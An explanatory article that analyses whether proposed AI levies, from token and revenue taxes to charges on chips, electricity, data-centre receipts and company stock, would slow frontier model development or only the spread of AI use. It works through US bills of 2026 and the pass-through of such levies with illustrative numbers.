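# Do Levies on AI Deployment Slow Frontier Development or Only Diffusion?

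## Development, deployment and diffusion, and how a levy could reach each

An AI levy is a compulsory charge, such as a tax, fee, tariff or surcharge, on artificial intelligence or on something used to make or run it. In spring 2026, the economist Anton Korinek told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of taxing computing power had become "much more mainstream in the last three months", according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Proposals differ in their levy base, which is what the government calculates the charge on. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists bases ranging from data-centre electricity and imported chips to company revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, favour a surcharge on each sale of a model's services. The surcharge would be counted in tokens, the units of text or other data that a model reads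 and writes and that developers usually bill by.

Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, a critical piece, divides supporters of a levy into people who expect mass job loss and hope to slow it by making computing more expensive, and people who want a lasting source of revenue for a state that can no longer count on taxing wages. For the first group, it matters whether a levy slows the development of AI or its adoption. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, say the costs that AI imposes on others include both the displacement of workers and the systemic risks of rapid frontier development, meaning work on models more capable than any that exist. Workers lose jobs when employers use AI, whereas the risks of rapid frontier development arise when companies build the next model, and can do so before many people use it. A levy that only delayed employers'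 adoption of AI would ease the pressure on jobs without slowing frontier development.

### What a developer does with its computing power

Building and running AI models both take computing power, or compute, which means time on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory receive an allocation from their parent companies, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Developers use their compute for a few kinds of work.

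Research is the least familiar of these, and it includes much more than the final training run, in which a computer adjusts a model's parameters until it performs well. Before that run, a developer runs experiments at various sizes, generates artificial training data, tests which ideas hold up, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that the final runs behind its released models made up 9.6% of it. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also measure dollars, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments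 probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending. Even so, a developer with less money for research could cut a great deal besides the final run.

Inference is the computation done when someone uses a trained model. It brings in revenue when the users are customers. Some of this inference runs on cloud companies' own platforms, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may lack the control to switch those chips to research.

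Developers also use their own models internally, with no sale involved, and this use has been growing fast. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reaches that result by valuing what OpenAI's researchers consume at the prices outside customers would pay. (A coding agent is a model that writes and runs software with little supervision.) Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how much of AI research is done by AI. For one week in July 2026, the company put such AI-driven work at about 12% of its research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). An engineer would class much of this as inference, since a finished model is answering requests, while an accountant would class it as research.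 Anyone designing a levy on inference has to decide which classification to use.

### Where the money comes from

Customers and investors both pay for all this. Sales have to cover the cost of serving customers, and whatever remains can go to research, salaries and other expenses. Investors put in money ahead of sales because they expect larger sales later. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that its ability to develop, train, improve and deploy models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Development and deployment therefore draw on the same scarce input.

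A levy could therefore reduce research funding in two ways. It could leave developers less money from this year's sales, or it could lead investors to expect less from future sales and so invest less now. The first effect matters less for developers that already hold a lot of money. Anthropic, for example, took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Laboratories inside larger companies can also draw on their parents' income from other businesses, such as advertising.

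Research also helps sales, because better models attract buyers, and it increasingly helps further research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If that works, cutting a research budget today would have compounding effects, so a developer under financial pressure has a strong reason to cut something else first.

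### Three terms, and two cases that separate them

Frontier development is the research, experiments and training that produce models more capable than any before them. MiniMax trains models, but a company that catches up with what others have already built is not doing frontier development, however much compute it uses.

Deployment means running a trained model to do work, whether for customers or inside the company that made it. Diffusion is the spread of AI use through firms, households and public bodies. A developer can deploy a model in an afternoon, but diffusion takes longer because thousands of organisations have to find a use for the model, buy it and reorganise their work around it.

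In ordinary talk about "slowing AI" these run together, and in ordinary times they do tend to move together. Two cases pull them apart.

Suppose a company trains a model stronger than anything on sale and uses it only in-house, to write code and run experiments for its own researchers. The company has advanced the frontier and, in the sense used here, deployed the model, but there has been no diffusion because no hospital, bank or household has it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. It also finds that most of the definitions of "deploy" it reviews could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some explicitly include internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that a company's internal choices today determine what its external systems can do tomorrow,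 and that outsiders learn of those choices only when the company decides to disclose them. A percentage levy on sales would collect nothing from such a model because there is no sale to tax, though a levy on chips or electricity would still tax the cost of running it.

AI can diffuse without any frontier development. Suppose an accounting firm starts sorting invoices with a two-year-old model. Nobody has trained a new model, but the firm works differently, and if ten thousand firms do the same, the effect on clerical jobs could be large. If the firm uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, it may pay the original developer nothing.

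The accountants' case is fairly close to the present market. In June 2026 the trading firm Citadel Securities pointed to a "bifurcation" between frontier AI, which a few tech-heavy firms can afford, and the "everyday" AI that the rest of the economy uses (Fortune, 2026). If frontier developers earn most of their money from those few firms, a levy could deter many ordinary firms while only slightly reducing funding for frontier research. A levy that drove away the few large buyers would deter far fewer firms but reduce that funding much more.

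### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that a levy on AI use slows frontier development goes like this:

1. The levy raises the price that buyers pay, or cuts what the developer receives, or does some of each.
2. A higher price reduces use.
3. Lower receipts reduce research.
4. Less research delays new capabilities.

A levy slows diffusion if it raises the price and some buyers respond by using less AI or starting later, even if the other conditions on the list don't hold. Someone can accept this and still deny that the levy harms research, for example because investors replace the lost revenue.

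A levy slows development only if it reduces the developer's receipts, which can happen without any change in use. If the developer absorbs the entire levy to keep its customers, buyers pay the same price and use AI as much as before, so the levy could slow research but not diffusion. People who propose a tax to slow adoption usually intend the opposite, but the four premises allow this outcome.

Each premise also involves an effect of some size, and these sizes multiply. If receipts fall by 10% and research spending falls by half as much in proportion, research spending is 5% lower. The natural measure of what that reduction does is delay, meaning the extra time until a research budget or a capability reaches the level it would have had without the levy. Every premise could be true and the delay could still be too short to notice. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's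 Already Here*, describe a related tension at the start of the chain. A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while a tax that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down.

Some levies do not depend on the chain. Gordon and Patel also observe that a charge on the computing power developers use for training discourages that training directly, without customers having to change their behaviour first. The four premises apply to levies on use, which can affect research only through the market.

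### Three possible answers

One answer is that a levy slows only diffusion, because buyers bear it and some delay adopting AI, while research continues on money that the levy does not touch. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson implies something like this in a remark quoted by the Cato Institute (2026). He finds it reasonable to think about taxing computing power as a way "to slow down automation", which depends on employers adopting AI.

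Another view is that a levy would slow both development and diffusion. Senator Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, thinks a tax would slow American model development and send some of it elsewhere, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). The economist Pascual Restrepo has warned of slower applications and of development moving overseas.

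The remaining answer is that the levy reaches developers, but they react in ways that leave the pace of research unchanged or even increase it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues the milder version in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, which says that an American compute tax would slow adoption at home and push innovation abroad but "would not hinder global AI development". The stronger version builds on a point that Sam Manning of the research organisation GovAI makes in Fast Company Middle East, that developers short of chips face trade-offs in how they use them. If customers buy less, chips become available, and a developer might give them to its researchers. Manning does not draw that conclusion about levies, and it holds only if the chips can be switched from serving customers to research and somebody still pays for them.

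Rounds and ITIF disagree partly about geography. Both expect development to leave the United States. Rounds objects because America would fall behind, while ITIF adds that the world would get new models about as soon. These positions are compatible. Frontier development as defined above does not depend on country, so when a laboratory moves from California to the Gulf, the frontier slows only if the laboratory loses time, money or people in the move, though a senator may reasonably care more about where the laboratory is.

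### An illustrative developer

Suppose a developer has sales of 100 a year and serving costs of 40, the cost of running its models for customers. That leaves 60 for research, staff, other expenses and profit, not counting money from investors. The government then introduces a levy of 10% of the pre-levy price, which comes to 10 on the original volume of use. These figures are invented, but the developer's gross margin of 60% is in the middle of the 40% to 80% range that Epoch AI considers for Anthropic.

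Two extreme cases mark out the ground, both with use unchanged.

| | No levy | Developer absorbs the levy | Buyers pay the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Government collects | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Developer receives | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Serving costs | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Left for research and everything else | 60 | 50 | 60 |

If the developer absorbs a 10% levy, it loses a sixth of the revenue left after the cost of serving customers, because that cost does not fall. The developer loses nothing if buyers pay the levy and keep buying as much as before.

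Buyers who face a bill of 110 will probably use less. Suppose they cut their use by a tenth. The developer then receives 90 and spends 36 on serving them, which leaves 54, a tenth less than before. It no longer needs 4 worth of the chips it used to serve customers. It can return those chips if it rents them by the month, but if it signed for them years ahead, it still owes the 4 and has idle chips to put to another use.

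## What each proposed levy is charged on, and whether research falls inside it

The 10% levy in that example was charged on sales, so it did not tax research directly. Levies on other things, such as electricity, would fall directly on research.

Ramzanali lists 34 taxes. Ten fall on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on employers that automate. The other five change general taxes such as the corporate income tax. The employer taxes are the easiest to classify. A firm owes a layoff tax when it dismisses people, so the tax affects adoption but not a laboratory's experiments.

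People use the name "compute tax" for levies on different things. PYMNTS uses it for a levy on the processing power used both to train and to run AI, while Gordon and Patel use it for a levy on training. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply it to computing resources or the ownership of hardware, and they group taxes on the use of compute with token taxes.

Members of Congress proposed several levies in summer 2026 whose terms make good test cases, though none had got far. The House sent Representative Greg Casar's bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), to two committees in August. FastDemocracy's tracking page *S 4825* (2026) lists a June referral to the Finance Committee as the last action on Senator Bernie Sanders's bill. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsor has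 to reintroduce it.

### Tokens and revenue

Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, uses both bases. A company would calculate two amounts each year and pay the larger. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a legislation-tracking service, gives the terms. The first amount is 2% of the market value of the tokens that a company's models process. The second is 3% of what the company receives for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies. These rates apply while unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, is at or below 5%, and they increase as unemployment rises above that. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports the same starting rates.

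Casar said in a New York Times interview, reposted by TaxProf Blog, that without the double calculation companies could shrink their bills by changing the definition of a token. The worry is reasonable because, as Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) point out in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, each company defines its own tokens and the same prompt can produce different counts on different models. Taxing the value of tokens instead of their number reduces this problem, and the revenue calculation sets a minimum bill.

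Whether the levy would cover the tokens a developer uses for its own research is less clear, because published accounts of the bill differ. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes the first amount as the value of the tokens that companies "sell", which would exclude research. PRIA's "tokens processed" would include whatever a laboratory's own agents read and write. The bill's official title refers to "token usage", which is closer to the wider reading. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026) says that developing a foundation model can be enough to make a company liable, but this does not establish which tokens count. PRIA also mentions an exclusion for some research. If it covers commercial laboratories, the wider reading makes little difference to them, but if it covers only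 universities and nonprofits, a developer's research tokens could be subject to the levy.

Even then, most research would add nothing to the levy for now, because the developer pays the larger of the two amounts. Suppose the illustrative developer, with sales of 100, sells every token at market value and has no dealings with related companies. The revenue calculation gives 3. If its researchers and free users consume tokens worth another 20, the token calculation gives 2% of 120, or 2.4. This is less than 3, so the extra tokens don't change what the developer pays.

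Unsold tokens raise the company's bill only when they are worth more than half of its sales. With sales of 100, the two calculations tie when internal use is worth 50, and each further 1 of internal use adds 0.02 to the bill. A laboratory that sold nothing would pay 2% on the value of every token it used. Internal use may reach half of sales at some companies fairly soon, given how fast Emberson found it growing at OpenAI.

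Read literally, "tokens processed" could also include the training run itself, since a model processes enormous numbers of tokens during training. Putting a market value on those tokens would be awkward, because a developer training its own model doesn't sell them to anyone.

A plain revenue tax would not be charged on research, since research is not a sale. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% federal tax on the revenue from using models. If the illustrative developer absorbed such a tax, the amount it had left after serving costs would fall from 60 to 57, or by 5%.

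### Final and intermediate use

Economists who favor token taxes tend to want a narrower one than Casar's. They distinguish final use, when a person buys AI for their own purposes, from intermediate use, when a business uses it to make something else. A student who pays for a chatbot to plan a holiday is a final user. An accounting firm that sorts invoices with a model is an intermediate user, and so is a laboratory that uses a model to help build the next one.

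Under a value-added tax, each seller charges the tax, but a business can reclaim what it paid on its purchases, so the tax remains only on the final sale to a consumer. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments could tax tokens in the same way.

They justify the business exemption with a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971, known as production efficiency. Roughly, a government that needs revenue and is free to tax final goods should not tax the things firms use to make them, because a tax on inputs pushes firms into costlier ways of producing the same output. (The full theorem has further conditions, including one on how the government treats pure profits.)

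Suppose a job costs a firm 100 with AI or 105 with labour, so it picks AI. If the government then puts a 10% tax on business use of AI, the AI option rises to 110 and the firm hires people instead. The economy uses 5 more in resources to get the same result, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished product would raise revenue without changing the firm's choice.

Korinek and Lockwood classify a compute tax as a tax on capital, meaning equipment that firms build up in order to produce, so it discourages investment in AI infrastructure. They would mostly reserve it for a distant stage in which AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption, and they advise exempting AI development from it. A token tax falls on consumption if it exempts businesses, and they think it suits an earlier stage, when labour earns less but people are still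 the consumers. Frontier research would therefore fall outside the base of both taxes as they recommend them.

The argument concerns taxes meant to raise revenue, though. Korinek and Lockwood set aside taxes meant to change behaviour, including those meant to reflect the dangers of AI development. They also cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which a government that finds redistribution costly does better by departing from production efficiency and discouraging technology that replaces workers. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht takes the standard view and thinks a compute tax does about as badly as a tax can on output and waste, but he agrees that it would slow automation. In the example above, someone who wants firms to keep their staff might consider the extra 5 well spent.

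Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, charged as a percentage of the developer's bill, that would cover only inference for final consumers. Under its business exemption, the tax would not apply to a chatbot that one business sells to another or to a laboratory's own use. The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens and report the tax to the government. If outside counting proved unreliable, officials could use a typical rate for each kind of model and, after that, inspect the model's internal workings.

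This exemption protects automation as well as research, so the accounting firm would pay nothing. Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a type of robot tax, which is supposed to remove an employer's tax reason for choosing machines over people, but under their definition most of those employers would be exempt. They also discuss companies passing the tax on to consumers after replacing workers with AI, which makes sense only if those companies pay it. With the exemption in place, the levy would mainly slow the use of AI at home.

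Their paper also includes a table rating the "innovation risk" of seven taxes. It rates the token tax low, a tax on computing operations and the corporation tax high, and the other four medium. Irwin and colleagues give no method or data for these ratings, so they are judgements rather than estimates of lost research. The low rating for the token tax also depends on its business exemption, so it does not carry over to Casar's bill, a token tax meant to raise the cost of automating jobs.

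### Computing operations and chips

A levy could instead be charged on the number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Training and inference both consist of these operations, so a FLOP tax would cover research by default, including experiments, discarded models and the final training run, as well as customers' use of the models.

Irwin and colleagues object that the number of operations is a poor measure of economic value. If a developer generates the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, the FLOP tax halves while the token tax stays the same. The FLOP tax has a mixed effect on frontier development because it makes experiments more expensive but also gives developers a financial reason to look for more efficient methods, which is itself a branch of AI research. Gordon and Patel make a similar point about a levy on training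 compute, whose base shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

Lawmakers could narrow a FLOP tax by exempting training, or by taxing only training if they wanted a levy on research alone. According to Irwin and colleagues, cloud companies already collect information on whether a customer's job is training or inference, so the distinction is at least partly enforceable.

A levy on chips applies whether they are used for research or for serving customers, so their use doesn't have to be classified. The buyer pays once, often before deciding what the chip will do, and owes nothing more if the chip is moved from serving customers to research a year later. The levy makes all computing more expensive and gives a developer no tax reason to prefer one use over another. The Cato Institute criticizes such taxes for building up through every later stage of production, so that the final charge hidden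 in a product depends on the number of stages. This is the Diamond and Mirrlees objection again, and it applies to research as one of the stages.

Ramzanali lists a chip tariff and a chip export fee together, but they would affect American laboratories differently. A tariff raises the price of imported chips for American data centres unless it exempts them. With that exemption, it would hardly affect frontier research, because developers do that research in data centres. An export fee raises the price for buyers abroad. If some of them stop buying, American developers might find chips easier to get.

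### Electricity

In August 2026 Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The tax would plainly cover research. If a chip and its share of the cooling and networking draw 2 kilowatts, 500 chips reach the threshold, and frontier training runs use far more than that.

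But the charge is small. A chip that draws 2 kilowatts is taxed 2 cents an hour, which adds 0.5% to the price if the chip rents for $4 an hour. These are round assumptions for a current AI chip. A chip that draws 1 kilowatt and rents for $5 would cost 0.2% more, and one that draws 3 kilowatts and rents for $2 would cost 1.5% more. To raise the price of the $4 chip by 10%, the tax would have to be 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Older chips tend to rent for less without drawing proportionately less power, so the tax probably raises the price of cheap, everyday computing by a slightly larger percentage than the price of the newest hardware.

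Salinas expects the electricity tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, that implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or an average draw of about 20 gigawatts across all the data centres covered. The revenue would equal a little over 2% of the $75 billion in federal tax breaks that, according to Ramzanali, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received in 2025.

The illustrative developer shows why the rate matters so much. Suppose it spends 30 on research compute and 40 on serving customers. If the electricity tax raised all its computing costs by 0.5%, it would pay 0.35 more, including 0.15 for research. Under Casar's bill it would pay 3, even if the tax base included no research. If only a tenth of that 3 came out of the research budget, research would lose 0.3, twice what the electricity tax would add to the cost of research compute.

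Senator Elizabeth Warren has also proposed a fee on the electricity that large AI data centres use. Wamhoff and colleagues note that this kind of levy has a gap, because some data centres generate power on site, where no utility measures it. A developer with its own gas turbines might then do its research without paying the fee, unless the law required it to install a meter.

### Data-centre receipts and write-offs

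Senator Ron Wyden's plan, set out in a white paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026), would remove tax incentives for investment in data centres and create a new excise tax. Leddy describes the excise as a tax on the gross receipts of companies that operate data centres in the United States. Wyden asked for comments by the end of August and planned to publish draft legislation in the autumn.

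A tax on receipts would apply when a cloud company rents out chips, whether the customer is training a model or serving one. It would cover research at OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their compute. A company that trains models in its own data centre has no receipts to tax. Unless the law assigned a price to this internal use, Google DeepMind's research could go untaxed while OpenAI's was taxed, even though both used the same sort of chips for the same sort of work.

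The other part of Wyden's plan would end immediate write-offs for data centres. Under current law, a business can deduct the full cost of new equipment from its taxable profit in the year it buys it, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. Wamhoff and colleagues say the 2025 tax law made this permanent. A July bill from Senator Mark Warner would also limit the write-off for data centres, though accounts differ on how far. The Tax Foundation says it would deny certain AI data centres the full write-off, while Wamhoff and colleagues say it would tie the write-off to a centre's environmental and energy-efficient design. Both descriptions could be right if efficient centres kept the benefit.

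Losing the immediate write-off only delays a company's deduction, so it costs less than it may sound. Suppose a cloud company buys servers for $100 and pays the 21% corporate tax rate. An immediate deduction saves it $21 now. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years, starting now, saves it $4.20 a year, which is worth about $18.10 today at an 8% discount rate. The delay is roughly equivalent to a 3% rise in the price of the servers, or less if the law allows larger deductions in the early years.

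That 3% would apply whether the equipment is used for research or customer service, because the write-off doesn't depend on use. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, which means an extra deduction saves them nothing this year. The cloud companies they rent from do have taxable profits, so the change would affect these developers only as far as it raised their rents.

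### Company stock

Sanders's bill, the U.S. Congress' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI businesses, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Developing a large model and operating an AI data centre both count as AI businesses. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* reports that companies with other lines of business would have to separate their AI operations so that the tax fell only on those.

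So research helps to define who pays, but running one more experiment does not increase the tax owed. The tax itself also takes no money out of a research budget. If a company is worth 100 after the tax and wants to raise 10 for a training run, it has to sell new investors a stake of about 9%, regardless of who holds the old shares. The greater danger is what investors expect. Investors who think Congress might repeat the tax will pay less for the new shares, and those who expect the first tax will pay less for shares before it is imposed.

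Wamhoff and colleagues report estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or around $1,000 per American. That is $350 billion a year. The fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders has said the money would come from dividends. Because the fund would own only half of each company and the other shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, the companies would together have to pay out about $700 billion a year. Developers that are still losing money could hardly pay their part without cutting spending or raising more capital. The fund would also give the public a say in how the companies operate, which supporters might use to speed up or slow down research.

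### Hard cases

The bases differ most clearly on activities that are hard to classify as either research or sales. "Yes" in the table means the activity adds to the levy.

| Levy base | Free chatbot | Agent running a lab's experiments | Generating training data in-house | Final training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, final consumers only | No, if there is no bill | No | No | No |
| Tokens sold, or AI revenue | Only through any AI revenue it brings in | No | No | No |
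| Tokens processed | Yes | Yes, unless research is exempt | Yes, unless research is exempt | Unclear |
| Computing operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chips | Yes, through the hardware | Yes, through the hardware | Yes, through the hardware | Yes, through the hardware |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data-centre receipts | If the chips are rented | If the chips are rented | If the chips are rented | If the chips are rented |
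| Company stock | No | No | No | No |

A law that exempts training but charges for inference is hard to apply to an agent that runs experiments inside a laboratory. The agent writes code, launches a small training run, reads the results and decides what to try next. Its reading and writing are inference and the run is training, and both sometimes happen within the same minute on the same group of chips. The developer would have a reason to label as much of this as possible "training". A law that exempted all research would avoid the need to separate training from inference, but officials would then have to decide what counts as research, for example whether it includes an engineer fixing the billing system.

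Generating synthetic training data, which one model produces to train another, takes the same computation as answering a customer's request. If a developer generates the data itself, there is no sale and a revenue tax collects nothing. If it buys the same data from another AI company, the seller owes tax on the revenue. A levy on sales therefore gives developers a reason to do this work in-house, and it puts a smaller laboratory that has to buy from a larger one at a disadvantage. A value-added-style exemption for business purchases would remove this difference in treatment.

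Users of a free chatbot pay nothing, so a levy charged as a percentage of what they pay would raise nothing. A revenue tax could still cover income from advertising shown beside the answers, if the law counted that as AI revenue. Under the wider reading of Casar's bill, free tokens would count at market value. A developer with many free users would therefore reach the point where its unsold tokens were worth half its sales much sooner than one that sells mainly to businesses. After that, its research tokens would also add to its tax unless the law exempted them.

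The last case is a cloud company that uses its own model, say to write summaries for its search engine. If the model belongs to a separate subsidiary, the subsidiary's dealings with its parent could fall under the related-party rule in Casar's bill and be included in the 3% calculation. If one company owns both the model and the search engine, there may be no transaction to tax, and only a levy on tokens processed, or on the hardware and power used, would apply. The company's legal structure would then affect the tax on its most advanced model, at least until the Treasury wrote rules to prevent this.

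## Who pays the levy: users, developers or chip makers

Casar's bill would make AI companies pay the levy to the Treasury, but they could recover some of it by charging customers more or paying suppliers less. In *Amazon Passes France's Digital Services Tax on to Vendors*, Asen and Bunn distinguish a tax's legal incidence, which falls on whoever the law requires to pay it, from its economic incidence, which falls on whoever ends up with higher prices or a lower income. The argument's first premise, that a levy raises what buyers pay or cuts what developers receive, is about economic incidence.

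If prices are free to move, developers and customers share a levy in the same way whichever of them legally owes it. Suppose a service sells for 100 and the levy is 10. If the developer owes the levy and the price settles at 105, the developer keeps 95. If the customer owes it instead, the developer's price settles at 95 and the customer still pays 105 in total. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, trace this result to work by Jenkin in the early 1870s and show that it also holds for a monopoly.

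### The pass-through formula

Pass-through is the share of a levy that buyers pay through higher prices. In a competitive market, it depends on the price elasticities of demand and supply. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, written here as a positive number. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers increase their output when they receive 1% more per unit.

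Consider a levy of 1% of the price. If buyers bear a share *r* of it, their price rises by *r*% and they cut purchases by *r* times the demand elasticity. Sellers receive (1 − *r*)% less and cut output by (1 − *r*) times the supply elasticity. Purchases and sales have to match, so the two cuts must be equal, which gives:

pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

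The side that finds it harder to change its behaviour bears more of the levy. The table applies the formula to the 10% levy on the illustrative developer, using a demand elasticity of 1 only to keep the numbers round. The results are approximate because the formula is exact only for very small levies.

| Supply elasticity | Pass-through | Users pay | Developer keeps, before serving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
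| 0 (capacity is fixed) | 0% | 100 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 102 | 92 |
| 1 | 50% | 105 | 95 |
| 4 | 80% | 108 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 110 | 100 |

### Developers that set their own prices

The formula assumes that no seller is large enough to influence the price. A handful of companies sell frontier models, so each has some control over its prices. Pass-through then also depends on how demand changes as the price rises.

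Weyl and Fabinger show that a monopolist whose cost per unit is constant passes on exactly half of a levy if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If demand instead has the same elasticity at every price, the most profitable price is a fixed multiple of cost, so the monopolist passes on more than the whole levy. With an elasticity of 3, for example, the best price is 1.5 times cost, and a levy of 10 per unit raises it by 15. This happens because the customers who remain at a high price value the product most, so the seller can profitably charge them a larger markup.

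They expect this pattern for specialised products that some people value far more than others, and lower pass-through for practical products that save everyone about the same amount of money. AI models fit both descriptions. A bank that uses a model to find security holes may value it at many times what it pays, while firms that use one to sort invoices probably all save about the same amount.

*Pass-Through in a Multiproduct World* (Agrawal and Hoyt, 2019) shows that pass-through can exceed 100% even under perfect competition if a tax covers several products that buyers treat as substitutes, as a levy on all AI models would. So pass-through above 100% doesn't prove that a seller has market power.

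A monopolist also cannot escape a levy by passing it on, which matters for research budgets. It was already charging the most profitable price, so the sales it loses by charging more cancel out most of the gain. If the illustrative developer were a monopolist with straight-line demand, it would respond to the levy of 10 by raising its price to 105, and would lose a twelfth of its sales. It would have 50.4 left after serving costs and the levy, compared with 50 if it had held its price at 100. With constant-elasticity demand, it would raise its price to 125 and have about 52 left. Pass-through is 50% in the first case and 250% in the second, so users are affected very differently, but the developer loses between 8 and 10 of its original 60 in both.

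Actual developers have rivals, so they fall somewhere between this case and the competitive one, in which a developer that passes on half the levy loses only the other half. Many also charge less than the price that would maximize their current profit, to win customers. These developers have more room to recover a levy by raising prices, though this would slow their growth somewhat.

### Fixed capacity

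Suppose chips are so scarce that developers cannot serve more customers, and customers want exactly the amount available at a price of 100. If developers add a levy of 10 to the price, customers buy less and some chips sit idle. An idle chip earns nothing and costs nearly as much as a busy one, so each developer gains by cutting its price until its chips are full again. The price returns to 100, of which the government collects 10 and developers keep 90. People use as much AI as before, so the levy has no effect on diffusion. Its initial effect is entirely on developers' margins.

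The result changes if developers were charging less than they could and rationing access with usage limits or waiting lists. They could then add the levy to the price and still sell all their capacity, because the higher price would only reduce unmet demand. Users would pay the levy, but total use would again stay at capacity.

Capacity also has to be fixed for the customers the levy covers, which is a stricter condition than a worldwide shortage of chips. If Spain alone taxed AI use, a developer could sell the same chip time to customers in Germany for 100 and would not accept 90 from customers in Spain, so Spanish users would bear nearly all of the levy. A levy across the United States would cover much more of the market and leave developers fewer places to sell that capacity instead. A developer might also move some capacity to research.

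When capacity can expand freely, by contrast, companies add a data centre only if the price covers its cost plus the levy. If the price to users rose by less than 10, companies would build less until it had risen by the full 10.

### Which case fits late 2026

The market in late 2026 is closer to fixed capacity, at least over the first year or two of a levy. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which its amended prospectus describes as costing "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. A company pays a premium like that when it can't get enough on ordinary terms. Anthropic was able to buy more, so capacity was not fixed for Anthropic itself. Across the industry, though, somebody else would have used most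 of the chips rented at short notice.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that a major data centre takes about 24 months to go from project approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. In their financial model of a 100-megawatt centre, opening a year late costs an American owner about $550 million, while a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. They conclude that companies should be willing to pay at least double the usual price of power to open a year sooner. The model relies on public data and many assumptions, but its results are consistent with a Wall Street analyst's comment to them that anyone with power for AI chips will find customers whatever the power costs.

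Existing data centres would also keep running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that electricity generally costs less than 10% of an American AI data centre's annual revenue. An owner that has already paid for its chips would therefore still be far better off running them than switching them off, even with a levy of 10% of revenue.

Chips themselves are another limit. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, points to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor, as the scarce part that determines the cost of generating a model's answers. But production is growing quickly. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026) and expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in the coming financial year (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Raises Fiscal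 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds*, 2026).

Supply elasticity measures how much a levy would change the amount of computing capacity built, and it can be low even when capacity is growing fast. Companies have already ordered much of the capacity that will arrive in 2027, so a levy passed that year would probably change little of it. The levy could change what they order for 2029, however, so users should bear a larger share of it over time.

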